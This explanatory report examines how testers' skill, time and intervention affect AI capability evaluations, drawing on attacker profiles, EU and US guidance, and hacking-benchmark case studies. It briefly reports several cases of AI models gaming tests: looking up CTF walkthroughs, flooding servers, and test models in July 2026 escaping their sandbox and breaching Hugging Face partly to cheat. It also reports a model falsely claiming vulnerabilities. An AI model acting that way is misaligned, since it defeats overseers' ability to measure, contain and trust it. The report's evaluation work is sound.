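# How Testers' Expertise, Time and Assistance Affect AI Capability Evaluations

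## How the people running a test can change its result

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score its attempts and report the results. Some evaluations compare models for everyday uses such as programming or customer service. Others cover tasks that could cause serious harm if someone misused the model, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a dangerous virus. Developers and governments use scores on these dangerous tasks when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

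*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capability testing as necessary for judging an AI system's hazards, but says current tests cannot rule out that a system has a given harmful capability. Part of the difficulty comes from the testers, who choose the model's tools, write its instructions, decide when to give up and sometimes step in when it gets stuck. Two teams can therefore honestly report different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

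### Elicitation and scaffolds

A language model often performs well below its ability when it is given only a single question. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitor is the person or team that sets up and steers the model during an evaluation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and selecting the best, and having groups of models criticise each other's work. According to AISI, research has found that such techniques can improve performance about as much as training with five to twenty times as much computing power.

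Much of the elicitor's effort goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a hacking test, the scaffold might send the model a description of the target and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it on a test computer and sends back the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. A model working in such a loop is called an agent.

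In an autonomous run, an agent attempts a task with no human input after the start. In an assisted run, a human gives hints, picks actions or removes obstacles along the way. Even an autonomous run depends on the people who built the scaffold and wrote the opening instructions, and it can fail if they did either badly.

Elicitors do not always aim for the highest possible score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, wrote a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls for elicitation to the level that suits the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how a model will serve its customers should test it roughly as customers will use it. A government worried about a determined attacker needs to know what the model can do after someone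 has worked hard to draw out its abilities.

### Where people enter the test

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are a good example because both human hacking contests and AI tests use them. Each is a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the "flag". The puzzle's author might put the flag in a protected file on a deliberately flawed web server, so that anyone who can quote it has very probably broken in. A computer can score the answer in a fraction of a second, but people affect the result at every stage before that.

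Testers first pick the challenges and decide which tools the agent may use. An agent without a program for inspecting network traffic will fail challenges that need one, however much the model knows about networks. Testers then write prompts, read the records of failed attempts and revise the prompts. This takes skill, and it can be overdone, because prompts tuned to one set of challenges may work only on that set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to tune on one set of tasks and report the score from a separate set, which they don't read until tuning ends.

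The people running a test also decide when to stop. An agent usually has a limit on tokens, the fragments of text used to measure how much a model reads and writes. The elicitors stop at a deadline or when they run out of ideas. During the run, they may have to decide whether to help an agent that has hit a broken tool or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors.

Testers can easily check a flag from a capture-the-flag exercise, but a written laboratory plan is much harder to judge. A marker who has never done the procedure may pass a fluent plan containing a mistake that would make it fail. Many testers now have another language model do the marking with a detailed scoring guide, so the human judgement goes into writing the guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to check these automatic marks against human ones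 on a representative sample.

### Four things that "expert testers" can mean

A report that "experts" tested a model may be describing any of four variables, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Subject knowledge is expertise in the field being tested, such as virology or software security. It helps a tester ask for the right thing and notice when the answer is wrong. Skill with AI is the practised ability to instruct AI models, give them context, check their work and redirect them, in any field. A tester may have either without the other. For example, a virologist with thirty years of lab experience may have very little skill with AI. AISI makes much the same distinction between attackers' technical ability to apply elicitation techniques and the expertise they need to write good prompts and assess the responses. It adds that attackers also differ in how much computing power they can pay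 for.

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had measured how much AI helps people. Skill with AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, came up as a problem. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little from it because they wouldn't know how to use it. Six months of learning about generative AI might turn the same person's failure into success, even with the same model and no new knowledge of the subject. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to define participants by both their expertise in the field and their experience with AI.

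The third variable, working time, includes both the hours elicitors spend preparing the agent and the hours study participants spend on the task. An agent's token budget plays a similar role, though increasing it takes money rather than patience. Reports often omit these details. Another of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' published summaries can leave a reader unsure whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise.

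The last variable is help given during a run, which differs from elicitation beforehand because it responds to what the agent has just done. For example, a tester can tell the agent to "check every open port" before anyone knows where it will fail, whereas a tester who hints that it has overlooked port 8080 has watched it fail and knows, or at least suspects, the answer.

Testers' expertise, time and assistance tend to vary together, which makes their effects easy to confuse. Suppose a developer gives six virologists two weeks and an engineer to repair their prompts, and they score twice as high as a group of students who had one afternoon and no engineer. The virologists' expertise could explain the difference, but so could the extra time or the engineer's help. To find out, the developer would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by giving some of the students the same two weeks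 and the same engineer.

### Why a low score says less than a high one

A model that fails nine out of ten hacking tasks gets the same score whether it lacks the ability or the test setup prevented it from succeeding. The scaffold may have cut off the end of the instructions, the model may have refused on ethical grounds when different wording would have avoided the refusal, or the budget may have run out when the agent was two steps from solving the task.

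A little notation makes the point exact. Write s(m, e) for the score of model m under setup e, where the setup includes the prompts, the scaffold, the budget and the skill of whoever is steering. For a question about risk, the quantity of interest is the best score that the people of concern could reach with any setup available to them:

C = the maximum of s(m, e) over all those setups

An evaluation tries only a few setups. If a given group of people could also have built those setups, then, luck aside, the evaluation's best score is no higher than the best that group could get from the model. A high score therefore shows that the group could do at least that well, but a low score doesn't rule out that they could do much better.

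A small token budget can make a model seem far less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On narrower hacking puzzles, AISI estimated that the leading models could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human about two hours, given 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, they could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

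A low score is more informative once more effort stops changing it. AISI found that on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A tester who sees such a plateau can rule out the budget as the cause of a low score. Better prompts or a better scaffold might still raise scores at every budget, but only a tester with the skill to build them would find out. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used as a claim about one testing configuration.

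High scores are safer to interpret than low ones, provided the model earned them. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, has found models looking up walkthroughs of CTF challenges online, and crashing servers with a flood of traffic when the task called for exploiting a particular weakness. These shortcuts raise the score without measuring the ability being tested.

Undisclosed human help has the same effect, and it can happen without any intent to mislead. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, defend human intervention as a way to find the upper limit of what agents can do. If a CAPTCHA stops an agent whose task is to publish an app, the failure has little to do with the ability under test, and a person may as well clear it. They also want testers to specify what intervention they allow, and how much. Help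 is more of a problem when the obstacle is part of the task. Telling an agent which of five machines to attack takes ten seconds and may remove most of the difficulty. If testers then report only that the model solved the task, readers will credit it with a step that a human took. They will set the floor under C too high, because the result holds only for the model and the helper together.

### Uplift and the user gap

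The scores discussed so far measure what a model or an agent can do, but many questions about misuse concern how much more a person could do with a model than without it. Researchers answer these questions with uplift trials, which compare people who have AI access with similar people who do not. Randomised trials assign access by chance, so the two groups start out alike on average and a later difference in their scores is evidence that the model caused it. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, 15 were randomised trials with at least one group using AI and one without. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study run at the research institute RAND on hacking tasks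 that agents have since attempted as well.

Two quantities summarise what happens when people and a model work together:

uplift = score of users with the model − score of similar users without it

user gap = score of the model working alone − score of users working with it

In an invented example, users without AI score 10 out of 100 on a task, similar users with AI score 40, and the model alone, as an agent in a good scaffold, scores 55. Uplift is 40 − 10 = 30 points, and the user gap is 55 − 40 = 15 points. The users with AI therefore gained two thirds of the 45 points between the unaided users' score and the model's.

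Uplift and the gap can change independently. If the same users practise for a month and reach 50, uplift rises to 40 and the gap shrinks to 5, even though the model hasn't changed. If an elicitor builds a better scaffold and the model alone reaches 70, the gap for the original users doubles to 30, but their uplift stays the same. The gap is negative when users outscore the model alone because they contribute something it lacks.

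An ordinary two-group trial measures the uplift but not the gap, because it doesn't test the model by itself. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They define uplift as a ratio, which in the example is 40 / 10 = 4. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units, but it can make small gains look large when unaided scores are near zero. Users who go from 1 point to 4 also show a ratio of 4, though they gain only three points. When unaided users score zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that a new harm may have become possible.

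"Uplift" has several meanings, so readers of other work need to check which one is intended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* documents organisations using the term for any improvement in human performance, for help to bad actors in particular, and, in OpenAI's case, for the change in performance from one model version to the next.

### One model, three questions

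In the same invented example, a team of skilled elicitors who help the agent as it works gets a score of 80. Scores of 40, 55 and 80 are then all correct results for the same model.

The result of 40 helps estimate what ordinary users would manage with the model today, if the participants resemble the people of concern. The result of 55 helps estimate what someone could do by starting an agent, or a hundred at once, and leaving it to run unattended. The result of 80 comes closest to what a capable and patient group could achieve, and it includes whatever the group itself contributed. A regulator who sees only the 80 will overestimate the present danger from lone amateurs, while seeing only the 40 would lead them to underestimate the danger from a state's hacking unit.

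The amateurs' score will also go out of date sooner than the others. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that people often confuse how well users perform a task with AI now with how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of growing more skilled. The user gap gives a rough idea of the room for improvement. On a written task, novices who learned only to set up the agent and pass on its answer would move from 40 to 55 without any advance in AI. Closing the gap at a laboratory bench would take more than that, because somebody still has to do the pipetting.

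## Choosing a team that resembles the likely attacker

Before recruiting testers, evaluators need to decide whose misuse of the model they want to assess. They can record this in an attacker profile, which describes that person's or group's skills, time, money and tools. The profile guides whom they hire, how long those people work and how much help they get. Without one, a team tends to consist of whoever was available, and nobody can tell whose abilities the score represents.

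### What goes into a profile

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), gives the fullest official guidance on describing the likely attacker. For chemical and biological misuse, it separates states from three kinds of non-state attacker: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, an individual with advanced scientific training such as a PhD, and an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to a laboratory.

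The institute suggests describing each attacker along four dimensions: scientific expertise and laboratory experience, available time, the ability to obtain materials and facilities, and the ability to obtain and use AI models. Expertise includes practical know-how and the people an attacker can turn to for technical support. The ability to use models includes building tools around them and training them further on private data. For hacking, the institute considers motivation as well as sophistication. A ransomware gang and a state spy may be equally skilled, but only the gang eventually wants to be noticed, so they require different test tasks.

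*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that whether a model gives an attacker enough help depends on what the attacker already has. The post describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. They needed expert staff, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models but none of the other resources would have had only a list of untested sequences.

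A usable attacker profile gives figures for five things: the skills the attacker already has, the hours they can spend, their money, their tools and the people who might help them. It should list subject knowledge and skill with AI separately. It should also state the period over which the hours are spread, because someone who works on weekday evenings for a year can wait for a delivery or a better model, unlike someone with ten free days. Tools include the type of model access, since an ordinary chatbot subscription allows much less tinkering than a downloaded model that its owner can train further. Helpers might be colleagues, a paid freelancer or strangers on a forum. Figures such as "150 hours and €500" let a recruiter make several decisions that a phrase like "limited resources" would leave open.

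Some of these figures will be guesses. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends basing profiles on real data, past cases or expert opinion, and notes that government agencies have information about actual attackers that AI companies lack. Some of that information is too sensitive to make public. The institute suggests publishing the broad categories of attacker and perhaps sharing the detailed profiles only with a limited group.

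### Three profiles and the people they call for

The profiles below are invented, except for the funded group's size, budget and infrastructure, which come from a definition in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

| | Lone novice | Trained specialist | Funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in the test | Write a plan for a harmless stand-in laboratory procedure | Find and exploit a flaw in a test web service | Attack a simulated company network from start to finish |
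| Subject knowledge | School biology | Six years of testing software security | Ten experienced security professionals |
| Skill with AI | Uses chatbots daily, can't program | Can adapt a public scaffold | Two members can build a scaffold |
| Time | 150 hours over three months | 240 hours over six weeks | 6,400 hours over four months |
| Money and tools | €500, a laptop, a chatbot subscription | €5,000, standard security tools | €1 million, existing attack infrastructure |
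| Helpers | Strangers on forums | A former colleague, for ten hours | One another |
| Who plays the attacker | 60 non-biologists, each working alone | Five security testers, each working alone | One mixed team of security specialists and AI engineers |

Every resource in a profile needs a counterpart in the test, and anyone who helps the people playing the attacker should correspond to someone in the profile. Evaluators also need staff whom the attacker wouldn't have, such as markers and someone to reset passwords, but these staff have to take no part in the task.

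To represent a lone novice attacker, evaluators should recruit actual novices, because experts can't easily forget what they know. Asking a biologist to play a novice is cheaper, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's examples of evaluation methods include having a biosecurity expert question a model as a malicious actor might. For uplift trials, the institute advises matching participants' expertise to the attacker's and checking it with a preliminary test, for instance on the first day, rather than relying on what participants say about themselves. It also suggests giving them time to get used to the model and to writing prompts.

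Few volunteers will give 150 hours. When researchers must shorten a project, the institute tells them to shrink the task or extend the time in proportion. If the written plan is about a tenth of the novice's project, each participant should get about 15 hours, or 900 hours in total for all 60. A biologist writes the scoring guide and marks the plans but answers no questions. No engineer builds a scaffold for the participants, because the novice in the profile doesn't know an engineer.

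The trained specialist is easier to match, since the evaluators can hire people with the same career and pay them for the full six weeks. Five testers working 240 hours each come to 1,200 hours. A sixth security tester stands in for the former colleague in the profile, and each participant may consult this person for up to ten hours. Adding an AI engineer would probably raise the scores, but they would then measure what a specialist can do with an engineer's help. If that partnership is plausible, the evaluators should test it with a separate profile and group of participants.

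The funded group is the hardest to reproduce. The EU definition describes non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation and have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The definition is meant for setting how well developers must protect their models from theft, but it works just as well as a profile for a hacking evaluation. If "several months" means four and a working month is 160 hours, the group has 10 × 4 × 160 = 6,400 hours. Its test team needs people who can find software flaws, people who can move through a network once inside, engineers who can build and tune the scaffold, and someone to read the records of failed attempts.

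Very few evaluators can spend 6,400 hours on one test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that teams testing a model's safeguards make up for a shortfall in hours with extra resources, greater access to the model or an easier task, such as one divided into parts. The same adjustments can help a team measuring capability, but they make the result less informative. For example, a model that completes five separate stages of an attack, each from a fresh start, may still fail to complete all five in a row.

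### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice in July 2025. AI developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance in other ways. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules underlying the Code took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

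The full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers attackers and evaluators in separate appendices. In Appendix 3.2, developers who sign commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match how they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

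Appendix 3.4 covers the evaluation team, which must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". The drafters give three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

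The team must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. According to the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Developers must supply adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, including help finding software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower scores. Where appropriate, the team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

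These rules apply to the full assessment that developers carry out before putting a model on the market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests, don't have to meet them.

A team can have all the listed qualifications without resembling the likely attacker. Three virologists with doctorates and a machine-learning engineer would easily qualify and might stand in reasonably well for a funded group, but they can't stand in for a lone novice. To learn about novices, they would have to recruit some for a trial, and the listed qualifications would then apply to the people running the trial, not its participants. Most of the qualifications are also weak evidence of skill with AI. Someone with three years in software security meets the third qualification even if they have never used an AI agent. The duty in Appendix 3.2 to match attackers' elicitation should address this, but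 the appendix gives no method for showing that a team has done so.

The suggested 20 days also look short compared with the funded group's four months. Four evaluators working eight-hour days would put in 4 × 20 × 8 = 640 hours, a tenth of the attackers' time. This somewhat overstates the gap, because real attackers spend much of their time on the operation, and an evaluation team needs to match only their ability to get results from the model. Even so, a developer who treats 20 days as enough for every attacker profile will have trouble defending that choice for a well-funded attacker.

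Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the subject and experience of testing models, and they have a right to adequate access, information and time. The Code allows developers to rely on the evaluators' own statement that they have enough staff.

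Qualified people are scarce. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting said in an accompanying statement that few top experts want to work in government. They credited AISI's success in hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to head-hunting, unusually high pay and fast recruitment, and urged the EU's AI Office to do the same. For biological and chemical weapons, governments may also closely guard the knowledge that a tester would need.

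### US guidance and company frameworks

The American guidelines are voluntary. CAISI released the current version in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment, and the comment period closed that March. In December 2025, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the technology policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, still listed the comments as under review.

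The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft emphasizes comparing the evaluators with the attacker. It doesn't list credentials or set a minimum number of days. It says developers should elicit the best performance they can from the model and, if an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, take the difference into account when interpreting the result. Teams that test safeguards should also compare their expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. For these teams, the draft asks developers to document who was on the team, what expertise they had, how long they worked and what access they received.

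The two texts complement each other. Under the EU Code, a developer can defend its choice of staff by citing their qualifications, without comparing them to the likely attacker. Under the American draft, a developer is expected to make that comparison, but could do so with a badly qualified team as long as it was honest about the gap. Evaluation designers can use both texts by writing a profile of the attacker, listing the team's qualifications and hours beside it, and stating where the two differ.

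Developers set out their own procedures in safety frameworks. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for these frameworks, based on the Code. The template has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources, so a company that completes both at least tells readers whom it considers qualified to test its models.

### What testers disclose about their teams

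Companies' reports describe the model's resources as well as the testers', and the two are easy to confuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight AI companies reported with what the Code requires. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cites flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts per task in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help show how much opportunity the model had to succeed, but comparing the test with an attacker profile also requires knowing who wrote the prompts, what they knew about the subject and how many weeks they had.

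Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, built a private set of challenges covering skills such as analysing encryption and taking apart unfamiliar network protocols. Its post *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored close to zero on the hardest challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. The post credits "world-leading experts" with designing the challenges, but it doesn't give their number, their qualifications or the hours they worked, or identify who built the scaffolds.

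The missing details affect how to interpret the rise from near zero to 60%. Irregular says its results come from different generations of models with different scaffolds, and attributes the improvement to better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the model. If the people who built those tools were also among the world's leading experts, the 60% is what an exceptionally skilled group could get from the models. If two junior engineers built them in a week, many more attackers could do the same, which makes the result more worrying.

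Evaluators have good reasons to keep some of this private. Irregular withholds the design of its challenges to keep them out of models' training data, and publishing detailed attacker profiles could help attackers. Neither reason applies to a brief description of the testers' experience and time, such as "four engineers, each with at least five years in software security, spent six weeks on the scaffold".

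*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), an older study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, describes its teams in more detail. Groups of three role-played malicious actors and planned a biological attack. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between those made with and without a model.

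Besides the 12 main groups, the researchers assembled three with different backgrounds. Two had members with relevant operational experience but little background in biology or language models. The third group's members had extensive experience with language models but lacked biological or operational experience. This was a sensible way to test whether prior knowledge changes how much a model helps, but three groups were far too few to find out. Only one group represented AI specialists, so its score may reflect its three particular members, how well they got along, or luck. The study can't show which mix of skills makes the most dangerous team, and its main result concerns models that are now several generations old.

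### How real attackers have divided the work

Evaluators can check whether a profile is realistic by comparing it with real cases. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. Irregular describes the attackers as a skilled team that had built software to coordinate the model's work. The model helped with reconnaissance, writing attack code, planning movement through networks and handling data. The human operators chose the targets, made the key decisions and verified the model's output, because the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

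Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people needed at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The operators' work took few hours but a good deal of skill, since somebody had to build the coordinating software and recognise a false vulnerability on sight. A team that resembles these attackers therefore needs engineers who can build such software before the run and experienced operators during it, even if the operators spend most of the day waiting. An autonomous run might understate what such a group could do, because nobody would correct the model's errors.

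People have since played a smaller part in at least one attack. They may have set the underlying objectives, but AI models carried out much of the attack by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved from one system to another, partly to obtain information that would help them cheat on the test.

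OpenAI used test models and equipment that a lone amateur would not have at home. Still, an attacker profile from 2025 that assumed an experienced operator at every stage of a network attack now needs revising. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. For hacking, evaluators should add autonomous runs to that comparison even when the profile describes one unskilled person, because the AI agent may supply the skills that person lacks.

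## Subject specialists and generalists building the agent's tools

A team assembled to match an attacker profile may include people who know the field, people who know AI, or both, and any of them may build the scaffold. Security specialists might build a better hacking agent than general programmers would. Much of the evidence comes from teams that returned to a test on which models had done badly and got far higher scores, but other things besides expertise had usually changed between the two attempts.

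### Meta's memory tests and Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) introduced a set of security tests that Meta had built for language models. Some of them involved memory flaws, which are bugs that let an attacker corrupt the data a program is working with. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies more text into a space than it can hold, and the excess overwrites the neighbouring data. Each of these tests gave the model the source code of a short program and asked for an input that would exploit its flaw. Meta generated most of the programs at random so that models couldn't have memorised them.

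On buffer overflow tests, a model scored 0.5 for overwriting the target value and 1.0 for overwriting it with a value in the required range. Most models scored zero. On a more varied set of memory flaws, a model scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, published higher scores achieved with a framework called Naptime. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the varied set, which they call "advanced memory corruption".

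Meta's prompt had required an answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning, and the model could not run the program. Glazunov and Brand thought this unrealistically difficult, since human researchers form an idea, test it and try again. Naptime let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser for looking up parts of the program, a Python interpreter for calculations and building inputs, and a debugger for running the program and seeing where it failed. When the model reported success, the framework checked the claim automatically. The model also got up to 20 independent attempts of 16 steps each, because Glazunov and Brand had found it inefficient for a model to pursue several ideas within one attempt.

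In one published example, GPT-4 with Meta's prompt answered a test with a single string of Bs and As. In Naptime, it read the program function by function and found the flaw, but its first input had the wrong format. The debugger returned an error, the model corrected the input, and the program crashed.

### How much of the gain came from expertise

Glazunov and Brand's results for GPT-4 Turbo, the model that reached both top scores, make it possible to separate some of these changes.

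| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt and a crash detector, one attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, best of 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with detector) | 0.32 (with detector) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, best of 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

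The crash detector is a standard programming tool that exposes memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. The shortcut was a line in some test programs that made them crash on almost any unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. The earlier top score of 0.24 isn't in these results. It presumably belonged to a model that Project Zero didn't retest, because GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16.

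On buffer overflows, the tools and the room to reason mattered far more than the number of attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on a single attempt in Naptime, but only 0.20 after twenty attempts with Meta's prompt, and all of the successes with Meta's prompt were partial. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from such guessing to level off at around 0.50, however many attempts the model made.

On memory corruption, with the shortcut removed, the crash detector alone raised the score from 0.12 to 0.26 by recording crashes more reliably. Adding Naptime with one attempt raised it to 0.32, as did allowing 20 attempts without Naptime. Naptime with 20 attempts scored 0.55, well above the 0.38 expected if the two gains of 0.06 had added up. Extra attempts probably help a model more when it can test its ideas, since a model that can only guess tends to repeat the same kinds of guess.

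Few of these changes required a vulnerability researcher. AI researchers already knew that models do better when they reason step by step and get several attempts, and any experienced C programmer would think of a debugger. Project Zero's expertise shows more clearly in the crash detector and the discovery of the shortcut, which improved the measurement more than the agent. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained most from a single added sentence. Meta's prompt hadn't mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability, and when Glazunov and Brand told the model to find and exploit one, its buffer overflow score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

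Meta also had security expertise, as Bhatt and colleagues thank the company's offensive security and product security groups for their help. They wanted a test that didn't depend on any particular scaffold, and they ran the models with default settings to demonstrate it. Project Zero had been working for about a year on a tool for its own research. The teams therefore differed in purpose, and probably in time spent, at least as much as in knowledge of the subject. Because Naptime introduced reasoning, tools and feedback together, its results can't show which of them made the difference. A run that let the model reason but gave it no tools would have helped to separate their effects.

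### Four teams on one set of school puzzles

A second case involves more teams and an easier test. InterCode-CTF contains 100 challenges from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high school students. It is part of *InterCode* (2023), a framework for testing models on tasks that call for trial and error. The framework's developers solved 40 of the 100 with GPT-4. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. That September, the developers of an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 by giving the model tools to operate interactive programs such as debuggers. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, then solved 81 of 85 with a much simpler agent (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

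The four results are 40%, 30%, 72% and 95%, but they aren't comparable. Palisade left out 15 challenges, most of which needed internet resources the agent couldn't reach. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its 72 successes are 85% of the remaining challenges, and Palisade's lead falls from 23 percentage points to about 11. Palisade also counted a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, while Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list the InterCode and EnIGMA results as coming from single attempts.

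The models may also have had different amounts of prior exposure to the answers. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent using GPT-3.5 submitted flags that belonged to other challenges. They told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of the nine took only a turn or two, which suggested those challenges were just easy. The test was inconclusive, but the researchers thought leaked answers might explain part of GPT's advantage over Gemini.

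Palisade also reran InterCode's original agent on its own 85 challenges. GPT-4 again solved 40 (47%), and it solved 53 (62%) with ten attempts. Of the 55 percentage points between the first published result and Palisade's, about 7 therefore come from dropping challenges and 15 from allowing more attempts. The other 33 come from the new agent and newer models together.

Results for GPT-4o separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten. In Palisade's scaffold, with GPT-4o as the only model, it solved 79 in five. The change of scaffold therefore accounts for at least 36 more solved challenges. GPT-4o's 26 was well below the older GPT-4's 40, so a team that had kept the original scaffold might have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking.

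Turtayev and colleagues reached their result by reading logs over several weeks and fixing the problems they found. The agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so they gave it more turns. It could see only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result, so they gave it the full history and up to 3,500 characters per result. They had it write down a thought before each command and make a plan partway through. They also installed missing programs that the model had tried to use, so its attempts determined much of what the specialists added.

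To find out which changes mattered, they altered the finished agent one part at a time.

| Change to the finished agent | Challenges solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o does the planning instead of the stronger o1-preview | 79 |
| No added programs | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
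| GPT-4o mini does the work instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

The agent solved three fewer challenges without the added programs, the part that most resembles specialist knowledge, and eight fewer with the old way of extracting commands from the model's replies. These differences probably understate how much each part helped earlier in the project, since an agent with five attempts can often make up for one missing part. A gap of two or three challenges may also be luck.

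On this benchmark, ordinary persistence seems to have mattered more than specialist knowledge. This isn't a clean test of generalists, because the paper doesn't describe the team's security experience, and some of their choices, such as an operating system made for security testers, suggest some familiarity with the field. The challenges are also at school level, where the model may already have most of the knowledge it needs.

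### Experiments that keep the model fixed

Wei and colleagues removed the human expert. They gave one openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a computing budget of less than $36 and no outside help. Its initial success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges was 58% in a single attempt. In the most effective method, the model read the log of its own failed attempt, rewrote its instructions and tried again. This raised the success rate to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, and worked better than repeating the task with the same instructions.

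An attacker can use this method only if failed attempts have few consequences and success is easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for a puzzle solved on the attacker's own computer. But a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords limits failed attempts, so the attacker would have to improve the agent somewhere else and then succeed on the first try.

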